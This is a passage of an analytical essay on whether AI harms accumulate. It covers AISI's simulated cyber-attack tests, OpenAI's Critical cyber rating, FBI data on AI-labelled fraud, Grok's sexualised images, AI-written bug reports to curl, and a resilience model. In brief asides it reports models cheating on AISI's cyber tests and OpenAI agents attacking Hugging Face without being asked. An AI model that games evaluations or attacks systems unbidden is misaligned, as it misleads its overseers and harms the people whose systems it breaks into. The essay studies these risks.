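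AISI also has a harder simulation, Cooling Tower, based on an industrial control system. It is the closest of these tests to an attack on a power station or waterworks. In April Mythos Preview got stuck in the simulation's office computers and never reached the machinery. AISI reported in May that the newer version had completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

### Why success in a simulation doesn't show that AI can cause a blackout

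AISI lists several ways its test networks are easier than real ones. Nobody defends them, and they lack the tools companies use to detect intruders, so a model can take actions that would normally set off alarms without being thrown out. The designers made sure a route to the end exists and gave the model its initial access. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users would face. AISI therefore says its results show an ability to attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" networks, but that it can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

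A long attack is also very sensitive to small obstacles. Suppose, for simplicity, that the 32 steps are equally hard, that success at one doesn't affect the next, and that the model can't repeat a failed step. A 60% chance of finishing then requires a success rate of about 98.4% at each step:

0.984^32 ≈ 0.60

If defenders reduce an attacker's success rate to 95% at each step, the chance of finishing falls to about 19%. At 90%, it falls to about 3%. These figures overstate the drop because real attackers can retry a step or try another route, but a failed attempt may also alert the defenders.

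When nobody is watching, an attacker can raise the chance of success by trying repeatedly. A model that finishes 1 attempt in 10, like Kimi K3, has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. AISI's simulation resembles a hospital with old software and no security staff more than it resembles a well-run bank, so even an unreliable model could be dangerous to such a hospital.

To cause a blackout, an attacker who has taken over a network still has to understand the particular machinery, make it do something harmful and stop the operators from undoing it. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid, engineers restored power within hours by going to substations and operating equipment by hand. A catastrophe would require damage to many places at once, or damage that takes months to repair, and the published simulations don't test for either.

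These scores may also overstate what the models can do. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. It is unclear how many of the completed attacks, if any, involved cheating. A shortcut that works only in the test would inflate the score, but a real intruder could use some shortcuts too.

Testers can also underestimate models. AISI expects scores to keep rising if it lets models work for longer than its usual limit. On shorter tasks, it estimated in February 2026 that the length of task a model could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months, and two models then exceeded that trend. AISI is building new simulations with active defenders, which should give much better evidence about real targets.

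### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, "Critical", making it the first OpenAI model to receive that rating. The standard for the rating explicitly mentions well-protected systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to use them against many well-protected systems without a person directing every step.

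OpenAI had warned the public on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule out the rating. By September it had more test results and was no longer hedging, whereas in its earlier biology ratings it had described "High" as a precaution.

The security company Irregular also tested the model. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found and exploited several unknown flaws that OpenAI's previous model had missed in real products, including widely used software and mobile devices. But Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none at the "elite" level, so it still fails at much of what the best human hackers can do.

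The rating describes what the model can do with suitable tools and access, which is more than the public gets. OpenAI released Astra with stricter isolation and monitoring, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards may sometimes block legitimate work. The safeguards also have to guard against the model attacking something without being asked, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face.

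Astra's rating and AISI's scores measure different things, so neither can replace the other. An unknown flaw in a phone doesn't give anyone control of a power grid, and AISI's simulation contains weaknesses its designers added on purpose. As of late November 2026, AISI's blog listed no result for Astra on the 32-step attack.

### Fraud and impersonation

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports from victims, has the best official numbers on crimes that do damage by repetition. Its *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) shows total reported losses exceeding $20 billion for the first time and includes the center's first separate section on AI.

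According to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), 22,364 complaints to the FBI had an AI-related label, with losses of $893 million. These were about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that investment scams accounted for most of the AI-related losses, at $632 million.

The label means that AI came up in the complaint, but the crime may not have depended on it. The FBI warns that the total may be too low. Victims may never learn that a voice on the phone was cloned, and they can't tell whether a chatbot wrote the emails they received. The label could also cover crimes that didn't involve AI, since a fraudster who promises to invest people's savings with an AI trading program may not use any.

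The average loss in an AI-labelled complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Investment scams made up 71% of AI-labelled losses but only 41% of all losses. These scams tend to cost each victim a great deal with or without AI, so the higher average doesn't show that AI doubles what a criminal can steal.

There is no trend to report yet. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that 2025 is the first year for which the FBI counted AI separately. Fraud was growing anyway. Total losses rose by 26% in 2025, and HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives a 17% rise in complaints. One can still work out the most that the AI-labelled crimes could have added. The total for 2025 was $20.877 billion, so the increase on 2024 was:

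20.877 − (20.877 ÷ 1.26) ≈ $4.3 billion

0.893 ÷ 4.3 ≈ 0.21, or 21%

Crimes labeled as involving AI would explain only about a fifth of the increase, even if there had been none in 2024 and AI had made every one in 2025 possible. The rest came from crimes without that label. Some of those surely used AI that nobody noticed, so AI's true contribution could be larger, but we can't tell from these statistics how much.

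Impersonation is even harder to measure. The FBI reports that people pretending to be government officials took $797.9 million in 2025, but its list of losses by type of crime doesn't show how much of this involved AI. Impostors have phoned people about unpaid taxes for decades. A cloned voice is most useful for imitating someone the victim knows, such as a grandson or a boss, and those cases can fall under several of the FBI's categories.

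These losses are small for a country, though large for the victims. The $893 million is below the $1 billion threshold in California's legal definition of a catastrophe, which also requires the loss to come from a single incident. So much fraud could do wider damage only by changing how people behave, such as by making them distrust genuine calls from their bank, and the FBI doesn't count those effects.

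### Sexual images made without consent

Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that the use of AI to make intimate images without consent was well documented, but that systematic data on how common or severe it was remained limited. There is no official count comparable to the FBI's.

The case that drew most attention began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women, and sometimes children, to show them in bikinis or nearly naked. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children.

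The group reached this figure, about 190 images a minute, by examining a sample of 20,000 images and scaling up the result to everything Grok had produced in that period. The estimate counts sexualised images, some of which may have shown no real person or been made with consent. It also doesn't measure the number of victims, because users could make dozens of pictures of the same woman. In January X restricted the editing of real people's photographs, and regulators in Britain and the European Union opened investigations.

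Officials know roughly how many fraud victims complained, but not how much AI contributed. In Grok's case, AI made every image, though nobody knows how many people the images harmed. Earlier growth in faked pictures can't explain much of a surge like this. People had made them for years with editing software, but that took some skill, and they had to find somewhere to post the results. Grok made and posted the pictures in seconds, for free, on a network with hundreds of millions of users. The company behind it could therefore also remove most of the opportunity by changing that one product.

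### Does AI favour attackers?

A criminal who wants money will try a crime if:

chance of success × value of success > cost of an attempt

Suppose a scam works on one person in 1,000 and brings in $500 each time, so an attempt earns 50 cents on average. If writing to each target takes $5 of a person's time, the scam loses money. If an AI system writes each message for 5 cents, contacting everyone is profitable. By lowering the cost of each attempt, AI can greatly increase the number of frauds even if it is no more convincing than a person.

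Hacking has become cheaper too. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one full-length attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Anyone can download the last two. None of the four models finished the attack, and DeepSeek's got less far than the others, so these prices are for only part of an intrusion. But AISI found that the best downloadable models were only four to seven months behind the leading ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. If that gap holds, within a year anyone will have access to abilities that companies now restrict.

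Anthropic describes criminals who stole its customers' access keys and used them for new attacks, so the victims paid for the AI and the activity appeared to be theirs. AI also saves attackers time. One intruder went from a single stolen login token to complete control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, too fast for a defender who checks for alarms once a day.

Several things still limit attackers:

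- **Unreliable results.** People have to check what the AI claims to have found.
- **Access to the best models.** In the cyber cases that Anthropic described in September 2026, the attackers had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more powerful Fable and Mythos. One criminal tried more than a dozen ways of getting into an unreleased Claude model and failed every time.
- **Detection.** Companies can watch for misuse and ban accounts, though not when people run a downloaded model on their own computers.
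- **The rest of the crime.** A fraudster has to move the money without getting caught, and a saboteur has to know how a particular pump or transformer works.

A powerful state can already afford hackers skilled enough to attack a power grid, so cost may not be the main limit on such attacks. If a state hasn't blacked out a rival's cities, the likely reasons include fear of retaliation and a preference for keeping its access hidden in case of war. Cheaper hacking changes neither of these, but it matters more for groups that want to do such damage and have lacked the skilled people, so it matters whether AI mostly helps beginners or experts.

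### Do beginners or experts gain more?

Anthropic argues that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its best example is a lone French-speaking activist whose attacks might have taken a team a few years ago. In the spring of 2026, the activist broke into websites connected with European politics. The activist found a previously unknown flaw with Claude's help and copied about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

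But the activist also built a custom scanning tool and managed a group of AI agents, which doesn't sound like a beginner's work. At least two members of the Chinese-speaking group were undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company. These cases are good evidence that AI lets a few capable people do the work of many, but much weaker evidence that it can turn somebody with no training into a dangerous hacker.

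Guru and colleagues studied a larger group, 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account on the user's intentions and abilities, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible harm. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

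Users' technical skill was only weakly related to the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, which means that skill accounts for only about 8% of the variation in it. These data can't establish who gains most from AI, because the score measures how worrying an account looked, not whether the attack succeeded or how the same person would have done without AI. The sample also leaves out anyone skilled enough to avoid getting caught.

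Of the 832 accounts, 69% used AI to develop tools before an attack, such as malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network, the kind of work that AISI's simulation tests. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

Guru and colleagues think the most dangerous users differ from the rest mainly in the software they build around the model, which lets it carry out successive stages of an attack without a person. The 2025 espionage group got the maximum score of 100, although it used no more techniques than dozens of medium-risk accounts did. Building such software takes skill, which favours experts for now, but free versions of much of it are already available, so this advantage may not last.

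Nobody seems to have run a randomized trial for hacking like the laboratory trial in biology, with beginners and professionals assigned to attack a defended network with or without AI. On current evidence, beginners probably gain most in simple crimes such as fraud and fake images, where one convincing message or picture may be enough. Skilled groups probably gain more than beginners do in long intrusions, because they can tell when the AI is wrong and know what to do with the access it gives them. They are also the most able to attack a power grid or a hospital network.

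## Do these harms add up and make one another worse?

Fraud, stolen records, wrong answers and runaway test agents have so far caused damage well short of a catastrophe. According to the accumulative hypothesis, such damage adds up. This can happen only if some of the damage remains when the next harm occurs, or if one kind of harm makes another more likely or more severe. If people fully repaired each harm before the next one occurred, further harms would not bring a collapse any closer.

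### Repeated risk

A small risk that people face every year becomes a large one over a century. If a disaster has a chance *p* of happening in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* years is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A yearly chance of 0.1% comes to about 9.5% over 100 years, and a yearly chance of 1% comes to about 63%.

This is a good reason to take small yearly risks seriously, but the calculation leaves out accumulated damage. In it, a society faces the same chance of disaster in its hundredth year as in its first, because the years in between haven't weakened it.

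If damage accumulated, *p* would rise. Suppose *p* starts at 0.1% and lasting damage raises it by 3% of its value each year. By the hundredth year it would be about 1.9%, and the chance of a disaster at some point in the century would be about 46%, compared with 9.5% if *p* stayed constant. Even 20 years without a disaster would be almost no evidence of whether the risk was growing, because a society would get through them about 98% of the time with a constant risk and about 97% of the time with a growing one.

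### A simple model of resilience

A short equation can show how steady damage might leave a society open to collapse. It is only an illustration, fitted to no data. Let *R* stand for resilience, from 0 (collapse) to 1 (full strength), and let it change each year at the rate:

*a* × *R* × (1 − *R*) − *h*

Here *h* is the steady harm done each year, and the rest is repair. Repair includes the factor (1 − *R*) because a damaged society has more to fix, and the factor *R* because repair takes money, trust and working institutions, which a badly damaged society lacks. The number *a* sets the overall speed of repair.

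Repair exactly balances harm at two values of *R*:

*R* = ½ × (1 ± √(1 − 4*h*/*a*))

Society settles at the higher value. The lower value is a tipping point: if a shock pushes *R* below it, harm outpaces repair and *R* falls to zero. With *a* = 0.4, the results are:

| Yearly harm (*h*) | Where *R* settles | Tipping point | Sudden loss that leads to collapse | Years to make up half of a small loss |
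|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.05 | More than 0.89 | 1.9 |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.15 | More than 0.71 | 2.5 |
| 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.34 | More than 0.32 | 5.5 |
| Above 0.1 | Nowhere | None | None needed | Never |

Raising the harm from 0.02 to 0.09 lowers resilience by about 30% but shrinks the largest shock society can survive by about 65%. Society might therefore seem to be coping even after losing most of its margin of safety. If the harm exceeds 0.1, society collapses without any shock, because repair can never exceed 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1.

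Several harms together can ruin a society that could tolerate each one alone. Suppose that fraud, polluted information and accidents each do 0.04 of harm a year. *R* settles at 0.89 with one of them and at 0.72 with two. Adding the third, which is no worse than the others, brings the total to 0.12, and society collapses.

Even then the collapse could be hard to notice. At a yearly harm of 0.11, *R* takes about 40 years to fall from 1 to 0, and for 18 of those years it is between 0.6 and 0.4. People living through that period would see a slow decline that seemed to be levelling off.

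These results depend on the assumption that repair weakens as society does. If repair kept its full strength, *R* would change at the rate *a* × (1 − *R*) − *h*. The three harms together would then leave *R* at 0.70, and society would recover from a shock of any size. Harm would have to reach 0.4, four times the earlier limit, to bring *R* down to zero.

At low levels of harm, the two versions are almost indistinguishable. With *h* = 0.02, *R* settles at about 0.95 in both, and society recovers from small shocks at nearly the same speed. A healthy society's past recoveries from small shocks therefore can't show whether it has a tipping point.

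### Does the hypothesis leave out resistance?

People also fight back against things that harm them. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that writers on gradual AI catastrophe have mostly ignored this. He examines Kasirzadeh's paper and Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment. In his reading, both describe "exclusively" feedback that makes the harm worse, and the people in their scenarios mostly look on as their society slides towards disaster.

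Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks such passivity is unlikely because workers have resisted new machines before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. He admits these revolts often had little lasting effect. But he sees early signs of similar resistance to AI, such as the American screenwriters' strike of 2023, and expects skilled professionals to be better at organising than the machine-breakers were.

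He also expects the damage to vary by region, so a decline in one need not become global. The European Union, for example, has stricter AI laws and stronger protection for workers than the United States, so it may cope better with job losses.

His charge against Kasirzadeh is a little too strong. She mentions corrective feedback in a note, and her diagram of accumulating risk allows for partial recoveries. But when citizens resist surveillance in her account, their government responds with more of it, and she doesn't consider a case in which the resistance succeeds.

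The resilience model can include successful resistance if we assume that people respond to harm by repairing faster, so that *a* rises by 0.02 for every 0.01 of yearly harm. With the three harms together, *a* is then 0.64. Society settles at 0.75 instead of collapsing, and it can survive any sudden loss smaller than 0.5.

Resistance can also do damage. If the struggle over AI adds 0.05 of harm a year while *a* stays at 0.64, total harm is 0.17 a year. Repair can offset at most 0.16, so society collapses after all.

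Jedlička would probably accept that result, because he doesn't think resistance makes the future safe. He sees a serious risk of conflict, perhaps violent, between people who depend on AI and people it has harmed. By "social singularity" he means an upheaval caused by people's expectations of superhuman AI, whether or not anyone ever builds it. He warns that past success at correcting course doesn't guarantee future success, and accepts that the gradual scenarios could unfold for years before unrest interrupted them. He offers no way to estimate how strong the correcting forces are. His objection is a good reason to doubt that accumulated harm must end in collapse, but it doesn't show that people would stop the harm in time.

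Kasirzadeh wrote before Jedlička and doesn't answer him directly. Her closest reply is that the model's complexity is realistic and a good reason for monitoring.

That reply doesn't answer Jedlička's objection, which is that the model lacks some important parts, not that it has too many. Her call for monitoring even supports his objection, since regulators who spotted a dangerous threshold and acted on it would supply the kind of correction her scenario lacks. She acknowledges that researchers don't know how different kinds of feedback interact and would need to check any model against history and experiments. A simulation with both kinds of feedback would test her hypothesis more fairly, but its results would depend on how strong the modellers made each kind.

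### Failures that cross from one sector to another

Harms can also grow by causing one another. Suppose that each failure causes *m* further failures on average, and that *m* is below 1. A single failure then leads to a total, including itself, of:

1 + *m* + *m*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *m*)

If *m* is 0.6, the total is 2.5. If *m* reaches 1, the chain continues until someone breaks it or nothing is left to fail.

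Suppose two sectors, such as banking and electricity, each have an *m* of 0.6, and every failure in one also causes 0.3 failures in the other. Each failure then causes 0.9 more in all, and the total rises from 2.5 to 10. If the link strengthened from 0.3 to 0.4, the cascade would never die out by itself. A regulator who studied only one sector would find an *m* of 0.6 and could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

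Cascades like this have happened without AI. In the Italian blackout of September 2003, failing power stations knocked out parts of the communications network that helped control the grid, and more power stations then failed. Most of the country lost electricity, though most people had it back within a day. Kasirzadeh cites a theoretical study by Buldyrev and colleagues that took this blackout as its main example. She also points to COVID-19, which began as a health crisis in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide.

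Such cases show that damage in one sector can spread to others, but not how much AI strengthens the links between sectors. Kasirzadeh argues that AI does strengthen them but doesn't measure the effect. In her account, present AI systems affect particular groups of connected systems, whereas a superintelligence could affect almost everything. The narrower reach of present systems limits how far one fault can spread, so her hypothesis requires damage from several sources to combine.

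*The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) describes environmental harms from AI that spread across sectors through feedback. One example is the rebound effect, in which a more efficient technology becomes cheaper and people use so much more of it that the savings shrink or disappear. Google's total emissions were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, despite efficiency improvements and more renewable energy. That figure covers everything Google does, so it can't show how much of the rise came from AI or from rebound.

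Schön and colleagues say the size of these wider harms is uncertain. Their case studies draw on six interviews, two per industry, which they use as illustrations rather than as evidence of how common the harms are.

Emissions are easy to add together because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, and much of it stays in the air for a very long time. Lost trust, stolen records and faulty software, however, have no common unit, so no one has worked out how to combine them into the single number *h* that the resilience model uses.

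### Fake explosions and broken bridges

The clearest way to test whether pollution, accidents and attacks are linked is to look for cases in which one led to another. In a famous case on the morning of 22 May 2023, a picture that seemed to show an explosion near the Pentagon, and was probably AI-generated, spread on Twitter. Accounts with paid verification badges shared it, including one that posed as a Bloomberg news feed. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares, dipped by at most about 0.3% and recovered within minutes. The local fire department said there had been no explosion.

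Share prices move by a few tenths of a per cent on most days, so the fake picture may not have caused all of the dip. Even if it did, a hoax ten years earlier had a larger effect without AI. In April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a trusted news agency, and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The same index fell by almost 1%, wiping about $136 billion off share values, and then recovered within minutes.

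False information can cause physical disruption, as it did on the railways in north-west England in December 2025. After a minor earthquake, someone posted an image, apparently made with AI, of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped traffic at about half past midnight and sent people to inspect the bridge. They found nothing wrong, and trains were running again about an hour and a half later. The hoax delayed 32 trains, but the delay was short and Network Rail was right to check.

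False information can also get in the way of disaster relief. After Hurricane Helene struck the American south-east in 2024, many people shared an AI-generated picture of a crying girl holding a puppy in a boat. False rumours about FEMA, the federal disaster agency, were more damaging. After threats against its workers, FEMA paused door-to-door visits in parts of North Carolina for a few days. The rumours were mostly ordinary text and talk, and there is no good evidence that the picture contributed to the threats.

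Wars produce far more fakes, but the known effects are no larger. In March 2022, hackers used a Ukrainian television channel's website to post a fake video of President Zelensky telling his soldiers to surrender. He denied it in a video of his own that day, and no unit is known to have surrendered because of the fake. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the BBC's fact-checkers found that the three most popular fake videos had more than 100 million views between them, but that doesn't show that anyone believed the videos or acted on them.

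These effects lasted from minutes to days, partly because reporters could look at the Pentagon and engineers could walk to the bridge to check. A fake about something that nobody can visit, such as a secret troop movement, might last longer. The list may also be too reassuring, since it would not include a fake that nobody exposed.

### False bug reports

AI-written text has had a longer-lasting effect on computer security. The best-documented case is curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet. Apple has included it in macOS for 25 years, and thousands of Windows programs use its code. The project used to pay people who reported security flaws.

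People then began to send in chatbot-written reports. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, described them in a talk, *Don’t Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. The chatbots invented flaws and function names, but the reports were long and elaborate, and his team had to check every claim. By the end, fewer than one report in twenty was real. Three or four of the seven people on the security team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. At that rate, the team spent between 30 and 240 hours of work for every genuine flaw.

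Stenberg ended the rewards on 1 February 2026. By April the worthless reports were no longer a problem, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), but the total number of reports had doubled from the 2025 rate. Almost all of them involved AI, and 15% to 16% described real security flaws. For every 100 reports that had arrived in a given period of 2025, the change was roughly this:

| | 2025 | Spring 2026 |
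|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 200 |
| Real security flaws | Fewer than 5 | About 31 |
| Everything else | More than 95 | About 169 |

The team had more than six times as many flaws to fix. It also received far more reports that turned out not to describe a security flaw, though a larger share of these now identified ordinary bugs. With better AI models, a large number of bad reports had given way to an even larger number of good ones. It is hard to tell how much ending the rewards contributed to the improvement, because the AI models were getting better at the same time.

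In an informal poll, people from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they had seen the trend too. He warned that attackers could use the same tools to find the same flaws before overworked volunteers had time to fix them.

The curl team then took a break, announcing in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that it would accept no reports of security flaws from 1 July until 3 August. Stenberg wrote afterwards in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the maintainers had recovered their energy and that no emergency had arisen. He didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything from the pause, but said he would be surprised if they had.

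The relief didn't last. In mid-October the project released fixes for 22 security flaws at once, including only the third since 2021 that it had rated "high" (Stenberg, 2026). Later that month it began to handle less serious flaws in public so that more people could share the work, which gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before most users have the fix. A flood of AI-assisted text thus weakened protection against attack, which is the kind of link the accumulative hypothesis depends on. The effect is small, though, and no known attack has resulted from it.

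The damage could extend well beyond one group of programmers. IT staff at a large American power company asked Stenberg to update an old copy of curl's code that had known flaws. He couldn't help, because the copy belonged to another Windows program, and only that program's maker could replace it safely. A flaw can therefore remain on a power company's computers long after the curl team has fixed it.

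AI also does some of the repair. In his weekly newsletter, Stenberg (2025) reported that two companies' AI tools had produced a list of 809 possible problems in the code. About 15% were real, and the team fixed them:

0.15 × 809 ≈ 121

Those 121 problems are fixed in new copies of curl. If AI tools eventually find most of the old flaws in such software, the present overload could leave it safer than before. But programmers keep adding new flaws, and Stenberg doesn't know whether the number of reports will level off.

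The curl case has lasted so much longer than the Pentagon hoax partly because bug reports are harder to check. One look at the building disproved the picture for everyone, but each bug report needs its own investigation, and someone with an AI tool can produce the next one in far less time than an expert needs to judge it. Lasting effects are therefore most likely where claims are easy to make, hard to check and too important to ignore. Medical complaints, insurance claims and reports of crimes may also fit that description.

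### Why slow damage is hard to see

Even in the curl case, which Stenberg has documented unusually well, nobody can tell whether a tired team missed a flaw it would otherwise have caught. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives three reasons why people overlook slow damage. It has no dramatic moment that attracts attention. It is hard to attribute because other things in people's lives change too. It is also hard to measure because researchers have to decide which changes count as harm, how long to wait and what to compare them with.

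Li and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who use the same AI system again and again. In their hypothetical example, someone keeps asking a chatbot whether a quarrel proves that other people can't be trusted. Every reply might be sympathetic and reasonable, yet months of such replies could gradually make it harder for that person to consider another explanation. A safety test that counted bad replies would find none, so it could miss the accumulated harm. The order of replies also matters, because a good reply in the second month might undo the effect of the first month.

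Harms are difficult to attribute even in a careful experiment. Li and colleagues discuss one by Fang and others, who followed chatbot users for four weeks. The researchers assigned participants to different kinds of conversation and found that this had no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes, but loneliness could have led them to use it more, or something else could have caused both the heavier use and the worse outcomes.

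Averages can also hide harm. If one user in ten ends up 9 points worse off on some scale of well-being, and the other nine each end up 1 point better off, the average change is exactly zero:

0.1 × (−9) + 0.9 × 1 = 0

Looking at smaller groups might reveal the harm. But a researcher who checks enough groups will find one that seems worse off by chance, so it is better to choose the groups in advance.

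Li and colleagues rightly say that these difficulties are not evidence against the risk, but they are not evidence for it either, and nobody could disprove a hypothesis about harm that can't be detected. Studies of individual users can't settle the matter, because a society can have many lonely or misled people and still run its hospitals and power stations well.

In the resilience model, a society takes longer to recover from small shocks as it gets closer to the tipping point. In the example above, the time needed to make up half of a loss rises from about two years to more than five. Researchers could therefore run a better test by checking whether hospitals, markets and local governments are taking longer to return to normal after outages, floods and scandals of similar size. Many countries already have the records for this, though finding similar shocks would take work.

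A slower recovery wouldn't show that AI was the cause, since public debt, ageing populations and old equipment could have the same effect. Comparing places that adopted AI early with places that adopted it late would only partly separate AI's effect from these others, because the early adopters are mostly richer and differ in many other ways.

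## Can societies repair the damage as fast as it is done?

How much lasting damage AI does depends partly on how fast people repair it. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that repair can keep up in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades, which would give institutions time to adjust.

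### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor begin with the gap between what AI can do in a laboratory and how people use it. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, and then people have to change their habits and workplaces to use it. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, because owners first had to redesign them around production lines. Progress is even slower where mistakes can kill people. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to test each improvement cautiously on real roads.

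The rapid spread of chatbots looks like a counterexample. About 40% of American adults started using generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, compared with 20% for personal computers after three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive and chatbots cost little to try, so a fair comparison would also count the hours people spend using each.

Societies rely on companies' self-interest to prevent accidents, and on regulation where that fails. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, became the most successful self-driving car company. Cruise was more aggressive and lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

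"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the main defences against misuse belong outside the AI model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't tell whether the request comes from a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters and browsers that block fake websites can stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message.

They therefore prefer resilience to "nonproliferation", which means limiting who can get powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on downloadable models. Under such limits, more products would rely on the same few models and share their weaknesses. The limits would also fail if someone stole a model or found a cheaper way to train one, whereas better defences would still help.

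Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI, so their argument doesn't cover a nuclear crisis. They also admit that market pressure and regulation worked badly on social media. When a car crashes, it is usually clear which product failed, but researchers still argue over how recommender systems have affected society. The accumulative hypothesis mostly concerns harms that are hard to trace, so the essay's best examples of successful repair help little in judging it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such harms could be extremely serious, though they think them unlikely to be existential.

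### How the argument fared in 2026

The attack on Hugging Face confirmed one of their warnings, that making AI refuse to help with hacking would also deprive defenders of its help. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company did so because the safeguards on American models had hampered its defence. AISI's finding that the best downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones also fits their claim that restrictions gain little time.

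But the same attack weakens the argument from slow adoption, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though Hugging Face hadn't adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) likewise acknowledges that criminals don't have to wait for organisations to change how they work. Slow adoption therefore gives people more time to prepare for job losses than for attacks.

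They also argued in 2025 that an AI system would have to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that dangerous behaviour would lead to immediate shutdown and redesign. Testing safely screens out bad systems only if a system can fail the test without hurting anyone. In 2026, much of the harm happened during the tests themselves, and OpenAI missed warning signs for more than two months.

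Narayanan and Kapoor responded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* that OpenAI had taken inadequate precautions and that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they don't consider the control of AI agents a solved problem. They want AI companies to be legally liable for what their agents do, and want standards for how the companies are run. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with AI's abilities if people invest enough in it.

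That is a large condition, and Narayanan (2026) adds another. In his July lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, he defended the framework as correct unless there is a sharp break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better and better successors.

### Software: finding flaws and installing fixes

A software flaw stays dangerous until users install a fix. Once the flaw is found, someone has to write the fix, the makers of other products that contain the same code have to include it, and customers have to test and install it. AI has greatly sped up finding flaws and can help write fixes, but the later steps often depend on overworked staff and on machines that nobody can switch off during the day.

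Organisations were already too slow to install security fixes before AI agents could hack. Microsoft released a fix for the flaw behind WannaCry in March 2017, two months before the attack. In its 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, the telecoms company Verizon found that organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the serious flaws that attackers were known to be using. Attackers were trying to exploit such flaws across the internet within a median of five days.

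If AI speeds up discovery but not installation, the backlog can grow much faster than the number of discoveries. Suppose that a hospital's suppliers release 10 fixes a month and its staff can install 8. After a year, the backlog is:

12 × (10 − 8) = 24 fixes

If AI doubles the number of fixes and the staff can still install only 8 a month, it becomes:

12 × (20 − 8) = 144 fixes

Discoveries of software flaws have doubled, which has made the backlog of unfixed flaws six times as large. Leaving many of them unfixed won't matter, and discoveries may slow once AI has found most of the old flaws. Until then, attackers can learn where to look from each published fix, and they too can use AI to study it.

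The gap is smallest where updates install automatically, as they do on most phones and web browsers. Narayanan and Kapoor count schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the poorly defended places. They want governments to fund AI-assisted security testing there, and rewards for people who report flaws. They are encouraged that defenders adapted to earlier tools that found flaws far faster than any person could. But they admit that teenagers could bring down major websites for a time in the early internet, and they don't expect a smooth transition this time.

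In October 2026, news of a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, leaked a day before the fix was ready. Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in *AI #191* that many little-visited sites would never recover.

Fixing software too quickly can also cause harm, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed in 2024. *In Praise of the Typewriter*, a November opinion piece in Common Dreams, links recent outages in air travel and Microsoft services to a rush to repair flaws that AI had found. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* also mentions systems that crashed because of hurried fixes. Both are commentaries, not investigations, so the causes need confirmation. But the problem they describe is real, because an organisation that spends two weeks testing a fix stays open to attack during that time, while skipping the test may cause an outage.

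### Information: labels and provenance

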